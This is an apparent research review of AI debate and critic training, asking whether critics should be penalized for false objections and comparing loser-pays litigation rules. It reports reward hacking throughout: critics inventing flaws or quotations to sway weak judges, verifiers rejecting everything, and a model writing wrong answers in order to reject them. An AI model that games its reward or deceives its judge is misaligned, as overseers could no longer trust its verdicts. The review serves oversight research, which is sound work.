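Elasky and colleagues let their untrained critics agree with the answer. In the three pairings where debate helped, the share of debates in which judges rejected a correct answer changed by less than three percentage points. The code prompt told the critic that it would lose if it disagreed with a solution that the judge found correct, but no critic lost any reward for objecting.

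The published counts allow a calculation of how often the critics made each kind of mistake:

| Critic | Task | Correct answers it objected to | Wrong answers it approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Visual puzzles | 1% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Visual puzzles | 3% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Programming | 5% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Programming | 4% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 16% | 37% |

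These critics rarely objected to a correct answer, but they approved between a fifth and a half of the wrong ones. A critic that objects to everything never approves a wrong answer, but the judge then learns nothing from the fact that it objected and can only learn from the content of the critique. If a critic is free to agree, even a judge that can't follow the argument can learn something from whether the critic objects.

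The false objections also look more like mistakes than bluffs. In one debate, the critic traced a correct program by hand, skipped a line that reduces a counter, and concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3. The proposer pointed out the skipped line, but the critic repeated the same calculation. On a visual puzzle, a critic misread a 6 in the answer as a 7 and stood by its objection even after the proposer quoted the row again. A penalty would help with such errors only if it made the critic check more carefully.

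Elasky and colleagues suggest that the false objections were rarer on the puzzles because a made-up rule has to fit several worked examples, whereas a made-up account of what a program does can look plausible to a judge that doesn't run it. They recommend rewarding critics for testable objections, allowing critics to agree, and allowing judges to decide that neither side has supported its case.

Their critics' behaviour shows that, at least before training, a capable model often agrees when it is allowed to, but not how long it would keep agreeing under a reward that favours objections. Kenton and colleagues' critic was also free to agree, and at first it often did.

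### A training run with a penalty for misplaced doubt

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on the prover-estimator protocol, which does penalize the critic for false doubt. The penalty is the Brier score of the probability the critic gives each part of an argument. If it gives a true statement a probability of 10%, the penalty is 0.81. If it says 50%, the penalty is 0.25 whether the statement is true or false.

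The models were small versions of Llama, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, that answered questions about long reading passages. Stronger AI models decided whether the final statements were true. The critic did not improve steadily during training, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's behaviour barely changed. In a sample debate after training, the critic's probabilities were all close to 50%, which is the safest estimate for a model that can't tell true statements from false ones.

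The abstract describes agents that exploit the critic's weaknesses or stop conveying information, but the results mostly show models that learned very little. Guan and Hou attribute this to a basic mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way language models learn. They also mention more ordinary causes, including small models, shallow debates, and arguments whose parts had little to do with the original claim. These ordinary causes seem sufficient to explain the outcome, and Guan and Hou do not regard it as a refutation of the theory. The experiment can't show whether a penalty would reduce false objections or silence sound ones, because testing that requires a critic that can assess the statements.

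### Arguments that persuade without being false

The judges in these experiments were all language models, but Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) used human judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Each of 369 participants read a debate between two language models about a detective story and decided which of two suspects was guilty. In most debates, one side used a style meant to exploit a weakness in human judgment. It might argue at greater length, use professional jargon, commit logical fallacies, or make the reader anchor on an early piece of information.

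The manipulated side gained 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The average probably overstates the effect of a typical attempt, because the researchers kept only debates in which the style had already swayed at least one of six AI judges. They also told the debaters to use these styles, so the study doesn't show that training would produce them.

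A penalty for unfounded objections would miss much of this manipulation. The debaters were not allowed to invent facts, and a sound point expressed in jargon is still sound. Of the four styles, only fallacies would clearly make an objection unfounded. A word limit would restrict lengthy arguments but not the other three styles. Recognising the manipulation may offer some protection. Only about three in ten participants correctly identified the manipulated side, but they chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

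The order of speaking also appeared to matter. Participants chose correctly 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Qwen3-30B's critic, by contrast, gained an advantage from speaking last. Liu and colleagues used only four stories and kept the order fixed within each one, so two of the stories may have been easier. Even so, an order that works for an AI judge may not work for people.

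### Whether better answers make a penalty unnecessary

Training experiments give some support to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's argument that false objections are acceptable if they lead to better answers. In one run, Kenton and colleagues used the weakened judge, told the proposer to give wrong answers and told the critic to mislead the judge. The critic invented arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge believed many of them. The proposer still came to ignore its instructions, because solving the problems was the easier way to win. Its peak accuracy was roughly the same as in debates without those instructions.

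These results suggest that a penalty is optional if a designer cares only about accuracy on mathematics problems and keeps the critiques short. A penalty might even do harm by making the critic stop objecting, which would leave the proposer under no pressure.

The argument is weaker outside those conditions. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is likely unless something restrains the players. They could tell when a word limit was safe because they had the correct answers, but debate is meant for tasks where nobody has them. They also expect judges to find it harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones on subjective questions. On such questions, the bluffs might well earn bad answers as much reward as good ones, and nobody would see accuracy fall.

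Accuracy can also be steady but lower than it could be. Debate levelled off at 74.7%, below the 77.3% reached by training on the correct answers, and the researchers don't know why. False objections are a plausible cause, since each one that succeeds gives the proposer less reason to prefer a correct solution. Repeating the run with a penalty for false objections, and nothing else changed, would show whether removing them helps, but Kenton and colleagues did not try this.

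Rewarding false objections may cause problems even if developers discard the critiques after training and use only the proposer's answers. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the proposer and the critic are the same model with different prompts, and training in either role changes the same weights. The deployed model has therefore also been rewarded for nitpicking and, with a weak judge, for inventing quotations. The experiments did not test whether this makes the model less honest in other work, but the concern is reasonable because Kenton and colleagues cite earlier research in which models that learned to exploit their rewards became misaligned more broadly. Training the critic as a separate model would avoid this problem but would take twice the memory.

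## Rewards that mark critics down for false objections

Kenton and colleagues could train a model to tell right solutions from wrong ones when its reward depended on the true answers. Several other teams have trained critics in roughly this way, mostly to grade proofs or review code rather than to debate, and some also lowered the reward when a critic invented a flaw. Their results are the closest thing to direct evidence on whether such a penalty works in training. Nearly all these teams had expert ratings or known answers, which debate is meant to work without.

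### How CriticGPT's raters counted invented bugs

An early example is CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI trained to point out bugs in code written by ChatGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes the method. Paid programmers first inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one. They then compared several critiques of the same code and rated each from 1 to 7 on whether it pointed out the inserted bug, whether it missed any severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick, whether it contained a "fake problem", how concise it was, and how good it was overall. OpenAI trained a second model to predict the overall rating and used its predictions as CriticGPT's reward.

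An invented bug carried no fixed penalty, because the raters decided how much each fault should count. Their instructions asked them to favour critiques that were accurate, complete, concise and free of nitpicks. They agreed with each other much more often on whether a critique mentioned the inserted bug than on whether it contained nitpicks. What a critic catches can be measured reliably against a list of known bugs, but no such list exists for the bugs it might invent.

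On code with naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human programmers 63% of the time. CriticGPT invented fewer bugs than ChatGPT did, but far more than the programmers did.

### Critics that invent more also catch more

McAleese and colleagues found that models that invented more bugs were also more likely to catch real ones, as one would expect if a longer list of complaints is more likely to include any particular bug. Training made CriticGPT more cautious, so more of its claims were true, but on naturally occurring bugs its critiques could be less complete than ChatGPT's. It also learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. This looks like chilling, although the researchers think a smaller training budget partly explains why the critiques were less complete.

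They compensated with a search method that they call Force Sampling Beam Search. A program makes the critic begin by quoting part of the code, which obliges it to comment on that part. The program samples four continuations, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, makes the critic quote another part, and repeats this for four rounds. From the 28 critiques produced along the way, it selects the one with the highest value of

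reward-model score + *m* × number of quoted passages.

The number *m* has the opposite effect of a flat penalty, because it adds the same bonus to a critique's score for every objection, sound or not. Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 before the bonus and one with four comments scores 0.7. The search picks the shorter critique if *m* is below 0.15 and the longer one if *m* is higher. As the researchers raised *m*, the average number of comments rose from two to five, and the critiques became more complete but contained more spurious claims.

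This method lets a developer choose a point on the trade-off without retraining the critic. McAleese and colleagues did not know which point was best, because finding out would have required collecting ratings and training a separate model for each setting, which was too expensive. Their results therefore show that critics invent more bugs when they catch more, but not how many invented bugs are worth accepting.

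When programmers edited CriticGPT's critiques, often by deleting comments, the edited versions contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own critiques and caught about as many bugs. Checking each objection before anyone acts on it seems to remove more false objections than true ones.

### Paying only for flaws that exist

For DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues gave this checking job to another model. Their verifier reads a proof, lists any flaws and assigns a score. A complete and rigorous proof should get 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps 0.5, and a fatally flawed proof 0. At first, the verifier's reward combined a format term, which was 1 if the output had the required layout and 0 otherwise, with a score term, which was 1 minus the distance between the verifier's score and the mathematicians' score. The reward did not depend on whether the listed flaws were real.

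Mathematicians then rated a sample of the verifier's analyses, and the team trained a meta-verifier to predict those ratings. The meta-verifier doesn't have to solve the problem or grade the proof. It checks whether the proof really does what the analysis describes, and whether each alleged flaw is a flaw. If every alleged flaw holds up, the rating is normally 1. If only some do, it is 0.5, and if none do, it is 0. The new reward is the product of all three terms:

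*R* = *R*(format) × *R*(score) × *R*(meta).

Suppose a proof about all whole numbers covers only the even ones, and mathematicians score it 0. The verifier also gives it 0, but the only error it reports is in a line of algebra that is correct. The format and score terms are both 1, so the old reward would be 1 × 1 = 1. The meta-verifier rates the analysis 0 because the algebra is correct, so the new reward is 1 × 1 × 0 = 0.

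The table applies the same rules to other cases, assuming correct formatting and an accurate meta-verifier.

| Experts' score | What the verifier does | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives 1 and lists no flaws | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Gives 0.5 and invents a flaw | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Gives 1 and lists no flaws | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | Gives 0.5 and invents a flaw | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | Gives 1 and lists no flaws | 0 | 0 |
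| 0 | Gives 0 and invents a flaw | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | Gives 0 and lists a real flaw and an invented one | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | Gives 0 and lists only a real flaw | 1 | 1 |

Compared with listing no flaws, inventing a small flaw in a correct proof now lowers the verifier's reward by 1 instead of 0.5. If the proof has small errors, inventing a small flaw used to raise the reward by 0.5 and now lowers it by 0.5. If the proof is fatally flawed, it used to raise the reward by 1 and now makes no difference, because the verifier earns 0 even if it passes the proof.

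Read literally, the rating rules also allow a verifier that suspects a flaw but can't locate it to give the proof 0 and list no flaws. The meta-verifier should then rate the analysis 0.5, because the score doesn't match what the analysis found. The verifier therefore earns 0.5 if the proof is fatally flawed and 0 if it is correct, whereas passing the proof earns 0 and 1 respectively. If the proof must be one or the other, the verifier should reject it without listing a flaw when it is more than two-thirds sure that the proof is fatally flawed. This is a reasonable compromise for obfuscated arguments.

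The three-level rating has two drawbacks. The rating is 0.5 whether half of the alleged flaws are invented or nine in ten are, so a verifier that has listed one real flaw and one invented one loses nothing by adding more guesses. And a verifier that is sure of one flaw gains nothing by mentioning a second, but loses half its reward if the second is wrong. The meta-verifier is instructed to ignore missed flaws. This hardly matters for grading, since one fatal flaw is enough to fail a proof, but it would matter to a programmer who wants to hear about every bug.

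### What the meta-verifier's own ratings show

On proofs held out from training, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its accuracy in predicting the experts' scores stayed the same. The unchanged accuracy is some of the best evidence that penalizing invented flaws need not suppress valid objections. If the verifier had stopped objecting to flawed proofs, it would have passed more of them and its accuracy would have fallen. It might still have mentioned fewer flaws per proof, which neither number measures.

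The 0.96 is weak evidence of improvement because it came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to score well with that same model. Part of the rise could come from analyses that the meta-verifier wrongly rates as sound. The team gives no matching figure from human experts. The penalty for false objections therefore still depends on a fallible judge, though this is probably a smaller problem with the meta-verifier if checking a stated flaw really is easier than finding one.

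There is also indirect evidence that the verifier's objections were good enough to learn from. Shao and colleagues trained a proof-writing model on the verifier's scores. Expert markers gave the model 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate mathematics competition, when it used a large amount of computation for searching and checking.

The system also came to depend less on experts. In the last two rounds of training, it labelled new proofs itself. It generated many analyses of each proof, and the meta-verifier ran several checks on each analysis that reported a flaw, accepting the analysis if most of them confirmed it. A proof received full marks if no reported flaw was confirmed. In quality checks, these labels agreed well with expert judgement. This setup is closer to the conditions of debate than most other experiments with trained critics, but the meta-verifier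 had learned from expert ratings of contest-style proofs, so the experiment can't show how it would do on work that no expert can rate.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, measured how often models reject invalid proofs for wrong or incomplete reasons. They collected 888 AI-written proofs of university-level theorems, and mathematicians marked the errors in each. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but rejected only 55.1% with an explanation that matched the mathematicians' notes. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore rested on wrong or incomplete reasons, and a reward based only on the verdict would have rewarded those too.

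Kong and colleagues also trained their own verifier with a meta-verification reward. Their meta-verifier agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time, but it was given the experts' notes, which made the task fairly easy. DeepSeek's meta-verifier works without such notes, so it is more useful for oversight but presumably less reliable.

The finished system accepts a proof only if all eight checks accept it. This catches more errors but also produces more false objections. If each check wrongly rejected 5% of valid proofs, and the mistakes were independent, the eight together would reject about a third of valid proofs. An overseer that asks for objections more often therefore has a greater need for critics that don't invent them.

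Another way to reward justified criticism is to check whether it helps correct the answer. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave a critic a reward of 0.7 for correctly judging whether a mathematical answer was right. The model then revised the answer after reading the critique. If the revised answer was right, the critic received another 0.7 if it had objected, or 0.1 if it had approved. The model became better at both criticising and solving problems than when it received only the first reward.

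Under the published formula, a critic that approves a correct answer earns 0.8 if the revision leaves it correct. A baseless objection to the same answer earns 0 if it misleads the reviser, but 0.7 if the reviser ignores it. The formula therefore penalizes a false objection heavily only when it misleads the reviser. This fits Brown-Cohen and Kenton's argument that false objections matter only through their effects, but it barely discourages harmless nitpicking. The designer also needs to know the right answer to calculate these rewards.

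*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a more direct reward formula for a model that checks whether a coding agent broke any of a list of rules. One term rewards the model for finding real violations, and another subtracts points for reporting excessive false ones. Because the terms are separate, a designer can raise the penalty for false reports without changing the reward for correct ones. DeepSeek's formula multiplies its terms, so a single zero makes the whole reward zero, however well the critic did otherwise.

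### Critics that approve nearly everything

A critic can avoid all false objections by never objecting. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to comment on each step of its own mathematical reasoning. After training on examples written by GPT-5, the model approved 98.8% of its correct answers but caught only 11.4% of its wrong ones. The researchers then trained two versions with reinforcement learning, rewarding one only for its answers and formatting, and the other also for correctly judging its final answer.

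| Training | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 98.8% | 11.4% |
| Reward for answers and format | 95.7% | 21.2% |
| Added reward for correct verdicts | 89.8% | 42.6% |

The first version would look like the best critic if only false objections were counted. Because about seven in ten answers were correct, a critic that approved everything would also have scored fairly well on accuracy. If 29 answers in 100 are wrong, the last version catches about nine more wrong answers than the first and makes about six more false objections. That makes the last version better overall, unless a false objection does almost one and a half times as much harm as a catch does good.

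The critic in this experiment judged its own work, which may have made it lenient. Shao and colleagues found that their proof writer also tended to grade its own proofs as correct, even where the separate verifier easily found flaws. But models can be lenient with other models' work too. In Kong and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs and rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. None of these critics had faced a penalty for false objections, so a penalty can't explain the flaws they missed. Because a critic may already object too rarely, a designer should measure what it misses before adding a penalty.

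### Verifiers that reject everything

Training can just as easily produce the opposite failure, a critic that rejects almost everything. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) rewarded a verifier for deciding correctly whether a mathematical solution was right. About 75% of the solutions in one training set were wrong, and the verifier soon learned to reject nearly all of them. Rejecting every solution earned more reward than assessing each one and being right 70% of the time would have. Training on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions fixed the problem.

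A verifier that can score well by guessing also gains little from checking. In an experiment reported in *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), 85% of the programs in the training set were wrong, and the reward depended only on the verdict. The model had tools for testing the programs, but its average number of tool calls fell from 4.9 to less than one. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy on new programs stayed between 56% and 58%.

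These verifiers learned to object constantly even though they lost reward for every false objection. The choice of penalty therefore has to account for the mix of right and wrong answers. Late in debate training, when most answers are right, the same pressure would favour constant approval, and penalising false objections would add to it.

Balancing right and wrong answers in the training data usually requires knowing which are right. Yang, Wang and colleagues kept one right and one wrong answer to each question, which raised their critic's accuracy from 74.9% to 78.6%. Kong and colleagues had mostly flawed proofs to train on, so they used models to repair some and added about 1,200 repaired proofs. An overseer without an answer key could estimate the balance only from the verdicts of the judge it is trying to improve.

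Yang, Wang and colleagues also found a stranger failure when the same model wrote the answers and criticised them, but only the critiques earned a reward. The model appeared to learn to write wrong answers deliberately and then reject them all. This didn't happen when the answers earned a reward too. Debates in which one model plays both roles could have the same problem, because rewarding the model for finding errors also gives it a reason to make them.

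### How critics respond to the size of a charge

Two of these teams also changed the rewards to see how the critic would respond. Yang, Wang and colleagues raised the reward for rejecting a wrong answer to 0.8 and lowered the reward for approving a right answer to 0.6. To maximize its expected reward, a critic should then object when it is more than 43% sure that the answer is wrong, instead of 50%. Swapping the two rewards moves the threshold to 57%. The trained critics shifted in the predicted directions, which suggests that even small changes in reward can make a critic object more or less readily.

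*Beyond the Verdict* reports the effect of penalizing the opposite mistake, approving a wrong program. With a penalty of 0.5, the share of approved programs that were correct rose from 83.7% to 86.7%, averaged over the test sets. But the share of correct programs that the model approved fell from 80.3% to 69.0%, so the modest gain in reliability came with a large increase in false objections. A penalty for false objections could have an equally lopsided effect in the other direction, although one pair of training runs is weak evidence of the exact tradeoff.

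A simple formula shows when early fines would silence a critic that is still learning. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies models that must either prove a statement or show that no proof exists, with supporting work that a program can check. When no proof exists, suppose that a bogus proof earns *D*, a valid refutation earns *E* and a failed refutation earns *F*. If *p* is the share of the model's refutations that pass the check, refutations survive training only if

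*p*(*E* − *F*) > *D* − *F*.

Suppose a valid refutation scores 1, a failed one scores 0 and a bogus proof scores 0.1. Training will teach the model to stop attempting refutations unless more than 10% of them succeed. If a failed refutation instead scores -0.5, that threshold rises to 40%. A model that starts with a 20% success rate would keep trying without the penalty but not with it, so a designer could add the penalty later, once the model succeeds more often.

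The condition uses the model's average success rate, so it may be too pessimistic about a critic that can recognize its good objections and raise only those. It also assumes an exact check. Such a check needs no answer key, which is an advantage over the other methods here, but few of the tasks that debate is meant for can be checked exactly.

### Training the model that receives the criticism

A false objection does no harm if the model it targets, or the judge, can resist it. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, trained models to respond well to criticism instead of training critics. A model answered a multiple-choice science question, received a comment that challenged its answer, endorsed it or simply asked it to check, and then answered again. The comments contained no information about the right answer. The reward depended on both answers:

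| First answer | Second answer | Name of the case | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Correction | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | Robustness | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Boundary | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | Sycophancy | −1.0 |

Keeping a correct first answer earns 1.6 more reward than abandoning it, while correcting a wrong one earns 1.1 more than keeping it. So even a model that would always find the right answer when its first was wrong should change its answer only if it is at least 59% sure that it made a mistake. The reward discourages giving in to criticism, but not so strongly that the model should ignore it.

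Average accuracy after the comment rose from 38.15% to 51.49% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 45.40% to 55.59% for one with 9 billion. Rewarding only the second answer made almost no difference. With the larger model, the four-case reward accounted for about half of the gain. Most of the rest came from focusing training on the second answer and adding a separate model to choose the final answer.

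Both trained models ended up switching from right answers to wrong ones more often than before training. The smaller one went from wrong to right on 19.1% of questions, up from 0.3%, but it also went from right to wrong on 5.5%, up from 1.4%. For the larger one, training had cut the right-to-wrong share from 2.7% to 1.7% before the researchers added the final model, which raised it to 4.6%.

The rewards also create an incentive to get the first answer wrong, because a wrong answer followed by a right one is rewarded more than two right answers. The researchers limited this incentive by applying the reward mainly to the second answer, and first answers didn't become noticeably worse.

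This approach leaves critics free to object, and the large rise in corrections suggests that it didn't teach the model to dismiss sound objections. However, the comments were vague prompts to reconsider, and an invented counterexample from a critic trained to win would be much harder to resist. Calculating the reward also requires knowing whether each answer is right.

### When the answer key is wrong

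Even when the correct answers are known, a designer can end up penalizing sound objections. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) reports tests in which AI code reviewers rejected a patch labeled correct in 27 cases. In 24 of them, the review named a real defect, usually one that the official fix shared. One review described a defect that did not occur, and the researchers could not verify the other two. If the reviewers had been penalized according to the labels, almost all the penalties would have been for objections that described real defects.

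The choice of label also changes how common false objections appear to be. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) considers a setting in which one program in ten has a defect, and reviewers must explain each objection and propose a fix. Of their rejections, 59.2% would concern correct code according to the benchmark's audited labels, but 34.7% according to the adjudicated rates. Reviewers who gave only a verdict made fewer false objections, which is a problem for any scheme that has to ask for reasons in order to check them.

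Checking the stated flaw, as DeepSeek's meta-verifier does, would show that those 24 reviews were justified. But DeepSeek's formula would still penalize them because it multiplies its terms together. If the label gives full marks to work with a real defect, a critic that fails the work for that defect gets a score term of 0, which makes its whole reward 0 however good its reasons are.

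## Loser-pays rules in the laboratory and in court

Researchers who train critics usually have at least a rough idea of which objections are sound. Court records rarely show which claims were sound, because often the only evidence that a claim deserved to win is that it won. To find out which claims a loser-pays rule deters, researchers can either stage artificial disputes and set the strength of each claim themselves, or compare real lawsuits under different rules and try to infer how strong the claims were.

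### Artificial lawsuits

Coughlan (1999), working with the economist Charles Plott, staged disputes between students at the California Institute of Technology. Ten or twelve students took part in each of six sessions and earned $25 to $30 on average. A session had 40 rounds, half under each rule. The computer paired the students anonymously, and the instructions called them Person A and Person B and never mentioned lawsuits. Each round went as follows:

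1. The computer told both students the strength of A's claim, which was 25%, 50% or 75%.
2. A either gave up or paid 2 cents to claim 48 cents from B.
3. B either paid the 48 cents or paid 2 cents to go to trial.
4. At trial, each student chose how much to spend on winning, and the computer drew the winner at random.

A's chance of winning was

*α* × *x*(A)/(*x*(A) + *x*(B)) + (1 − *α*) × strength,

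where *x* is what each student spent and *α* is the share of the outcome that depended on spending. In a debate, *α* would measure how far persuasion can move the judge.

The experimenters set the strength of each claim, so they could see how each rule affected weak and strong claims. Across 320 disputes under each rule, plaintiffs left 36% of the weakest claims unfiled under the American rule and 93% under loser-pays. Defendants paid the strongest claims in full, without a trial, 16% of the time under the American rule and 88% under loser-pays. Supporters of loser-pays would hope for both effects, but plaintiffs also left many claims with a strength of 50% unfiled under loser-pays. The share was 32% to 60%, depending on *α*, compared with at most 11% under the American rule.

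Some of those claims should have been worth filing. One example is a claim with a strength of 50% in the sessions where spending decided a quarter of the outcome. If both students had spent the predicted 8 cents each, A would have gained 14 cents on average by going to trial. A actually spent an average of 76 cents at trial, and B spent $1.21. At those levels, A had a 53% chance of paying both bills and could expect to lose about 84 cents, so it's not surprising that plaintiffs left more than half of these claims unfiled.

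Spending was far above the prediction at every level of *α* under loser-pays:

| Share of outcome that depends on spending | American rule, predicted | American rule, actual | Loser-pays, predicted | Loser-pays, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3¢ | 7¢ | 8¢ | 88¢ |
| 50% | 6¢ | 10¢ | 24¢ | $1.26 |
| 75% | 9¢ | 11¢ | 72¢ | $2.00 |

These are averages per person at trial, and $2.00 was the most that anyone could spend. Under loser-pays, trials fell from 80% of disputes to 12%, but average spending per dispute still rose by 78%. The loser-pays figures come from only about 40 trials, and the students who chose trial may have been unusually fond of gambling. Even so, average spending was at least five times higher under loser-pays for both plaintiffs and defendants, whatever the strength of the claim.

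In another 340 disputes, each student had only a 60% chance of learning the true strength of the claim. This setup is closer to debate, where critics are often unsure. Trials under loser-pays became about twice as common, at 26%, and spending per dispute was about three times as high as under the American rule.

Under loser-pays, a plaintiff's potential loss depends on how much the other side spends, and the students drove that spending up. A debate designer can avoid this problem by fixing the fine in advance instead of basing it on how much effort it took to refute the objection.

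### Other experiments

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether loser-pays leads to more settlements. Main and Park (2000) found that the two sides settled equally often under both rules, but that settlement amounts under loser-pays were higher when the claimant was likely to win. According to Coughlan, an experiment with fixed legal costs by Coursey and Stanley (1988) produced more settlements under loser-pays. Coughlan and Plott's students also settled more often under loser-pays, but their defendants had to pay everything or nothing, which is a poor imitation of real bargaining.

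Main and Park's result supports the idea that a loser-pays rule strengthens good claims. But it concerns settlements, so it can't show which claims people would decide not to bring.

A more recent experiment suggests that loser-pays may fail to deter weak claims, depending on how lawyers are paid. In *Legal Fees, Cost-Shifting Rules and Litigation*, Gabuthy, Peterle and Tisserand (2021) varied both the cost rule and the type of fee. Combining loser-pays with contingent fees, which depend on winning, gave lawyers the best incentives to work hard but also encouraged frivolous suits. In most debate schemes, one model both decides whether to object and argues the objection, so there is no lawyer whose interests differ from the client's.

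### Florida's experiment with loser-pays

The best-known test outside the laboratory was in Florida, which introduced loser-pays for medical malpractice suits in 1980. Doctors had pushed for the rule, but by 1985 they were pressing to repeal it. They complained that it had greatly increased legal spending, and pointed to a doctor who had faced a multi-million-dollar bill for a plaintiff's lawyers. The state repealed it that year.

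Snyder and Hughes (1990), in *The English Rule for Allocating Legal Costs*, and Hughes and Snyder (1995), in *Litigation and Settlement under the English and American Rules*, used insurers' records to compare claims under the two rules. They had about 8,050 Florida claims from October 1985 to June 1988, two thirds of them covered by loser-pays, and added older claims from a national association of insurance regulators. Helland and Yoon (2014), in *Estimating Effects of English Rule on Litigation Outcomes*, report the main results:

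- Claimants dropped 53.9% of claims under loser-pays and 43.5% under the American rule.
- Of the claims that remained, 87.6% settled under loser-pays and 81.1% under the American rule.
- Plaintiffs won 21.6% of trials under loser-pays and 11.4% under the American rule.
- The average award to a winning plaintiff was $321,346 under loser-pays and $215,828 under the American rule, in 1980 dollars.

Settlements were also larger under loser-pays. Combining the percentages from the two papers gives a rough picture of what happened to every 1,000 claims:

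| Outcome | American rule | Loser-pays |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped without payment | 435 | 539 |
| Settled | 458 | 404 |
| Lost at trial | 95 | 45 |
| Won at trial | 12 | 12 |

The share of trials that plaintiffs won almost doubled because they lost half as many, while the number of wins stayed the same. One would expect this from a rule that deters only hopeless claims. But there were also 54 fewer settlements, and some of the people who did not get one may well have had good claims. The table also leaves out injured people who never made a claim.

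### Why better results don't prove that only weak claims left

Suppose that 100 people would sue without a loser-pays rule, and 30 of them would win. The state then introduces the rule, and 40 people who each had a 10% chance of winning decide not to sue. They would have won about 4 suits, so the remaining 60 people win about 26, and the success rate rises from 30% to 43%.

The 40 may have had groundless claims, or they may have had claims as good as anyone else's but couldn't pay for an expert witness and couldn't risk having to pay both sides' lawyers. The court records would look the same in either case, or if the 40 were a mix of the two.

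Larger awards are just as ambiguous. Compensation often covers lost earnings, so the average award can rise when people on low incomes stop suing. It can also rise if the same people sue but spend more on presenting their cases.

The same problem would arise in a debate with a fine for failed objections. If the judge upholds a larger share of objections after the designer introduces the fine, the critic may be bluffing less, but it may also be withholding sound objections that are hard to prove, such as objections to obfuscated arguments. To find out, the designer could plant known flaws, as McAleese and colleagues' programmers did, and compare how many the critic reports with and without the fine.

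### A second look at Florida

Helland and Yoon repeated the comparison using Florida claims closed between 1976 and 1989. They kept only the roughly 6,000 suits in which both the injury and the filing clearly fell under the same rule. Two of the earlier results reversed. Under loser-pays, plaintiffs dropped slightly fewer suits than under the American rule (32.9% against 35.7%), and the remaining suits settled less often (74.2% against 79.5%).

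These contradictions remained when Helland and Yoon imitated the earlier sample as closely as they could. They suspect that the settlement results differ because of a different definition of a trial, or because of the older national claims, which are no longer available. If they are right, loser-pays did not make claimants more likely to give up, and the neat pattern in the table above may come from the choice of data. They did confirm that plaintiffs won a larger share of trials under loser-pays, 25.2% compared with 17.1% without it.

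Comparing awards was harder because the rule also affected which suits went to trial. Among suits that plaintiffs did not drop, 25.8% went to trial under loser-pays and 20.5% under the American rule. About one in five trials under loser-pays would therefore have ended in a settlement under the American rule, but nobody knows which ones. Helland and Yoon calculated awards under loser-pays twice, once without the fifth of trials with the largest awards and once without the fifth with the smallest. The true figure for suits that would have gone to trial under either rule should lie between the two results.

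In 2011 dollars, the median award for such suits was between $334,639 and $685,172 under loser-pays, compared with $225,071 under the American rule. The average award may have risen or fallen. The average settlement also seemed to rise, but this result became inconclusive once Helland and Yoon allowed that the rule might have affected which suits plaintiffs dropped.

The method assumes that any suit that settled under loser-pays would also have settled under the American rule. Helland and Yoon point out that standard theory predicts this and that nobody can test it. The assumption is questionable, since Coughlan and Plott's students went to trial far less often under loser-pays, partly because trials had become so expensive. And even if the median award did rise, Florida's records include no independent measure of whether the doctor was at fault, so they can't show how far the rule deterred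 weak claims and how far it deterred sound ones.

The filing dates suggest that plaintiffs cared about the rule. Filings by people injured in 1984 jumped in August and September 1985, just before the repeal, as if they hoped to keep loser-pays. A smaller rush came before July 1980 among people injured in 1979, who presumably wanted to avoid it. This fits the theory that loser-pays favours stronger claims, meaning those with a better than 50% chance of winning if both sides have the same legal costs. But a plaintiff's chances depend on what they can afford as well as on what happened to them, so even their choice of when to file is not clear evidence about merit.

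### Partial and capped rules

Since 1900, Alaska has required losing parties to pay some of their opponents' legal costs. *Alaska's English Rule* (Di Pietro, Carns and Kelley, 1995), a study for the state's judicial council, included interviews with 161 randomly selected, experienced litigators and every state and federal trial judge in Anchorage. The council reports that the rule played only a minor role in most cases. Courts ordered these payments, or winners collected them, in only a small percentage of civil cases. Where the rule mattered, its effects were complex and often contradictory.

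Interviews with lawyers can show why a particular client decided not to sue, but they are a poor way to count lost claims because lawyers meet only the people who consult them. The study therefore can't show how many of the deterred claims were sound. A fine in debate could also have more effect than Alaska's rule, which may be weak because winners seldom receive the money. A training program would impose the fine every time the judge rejected an objection.

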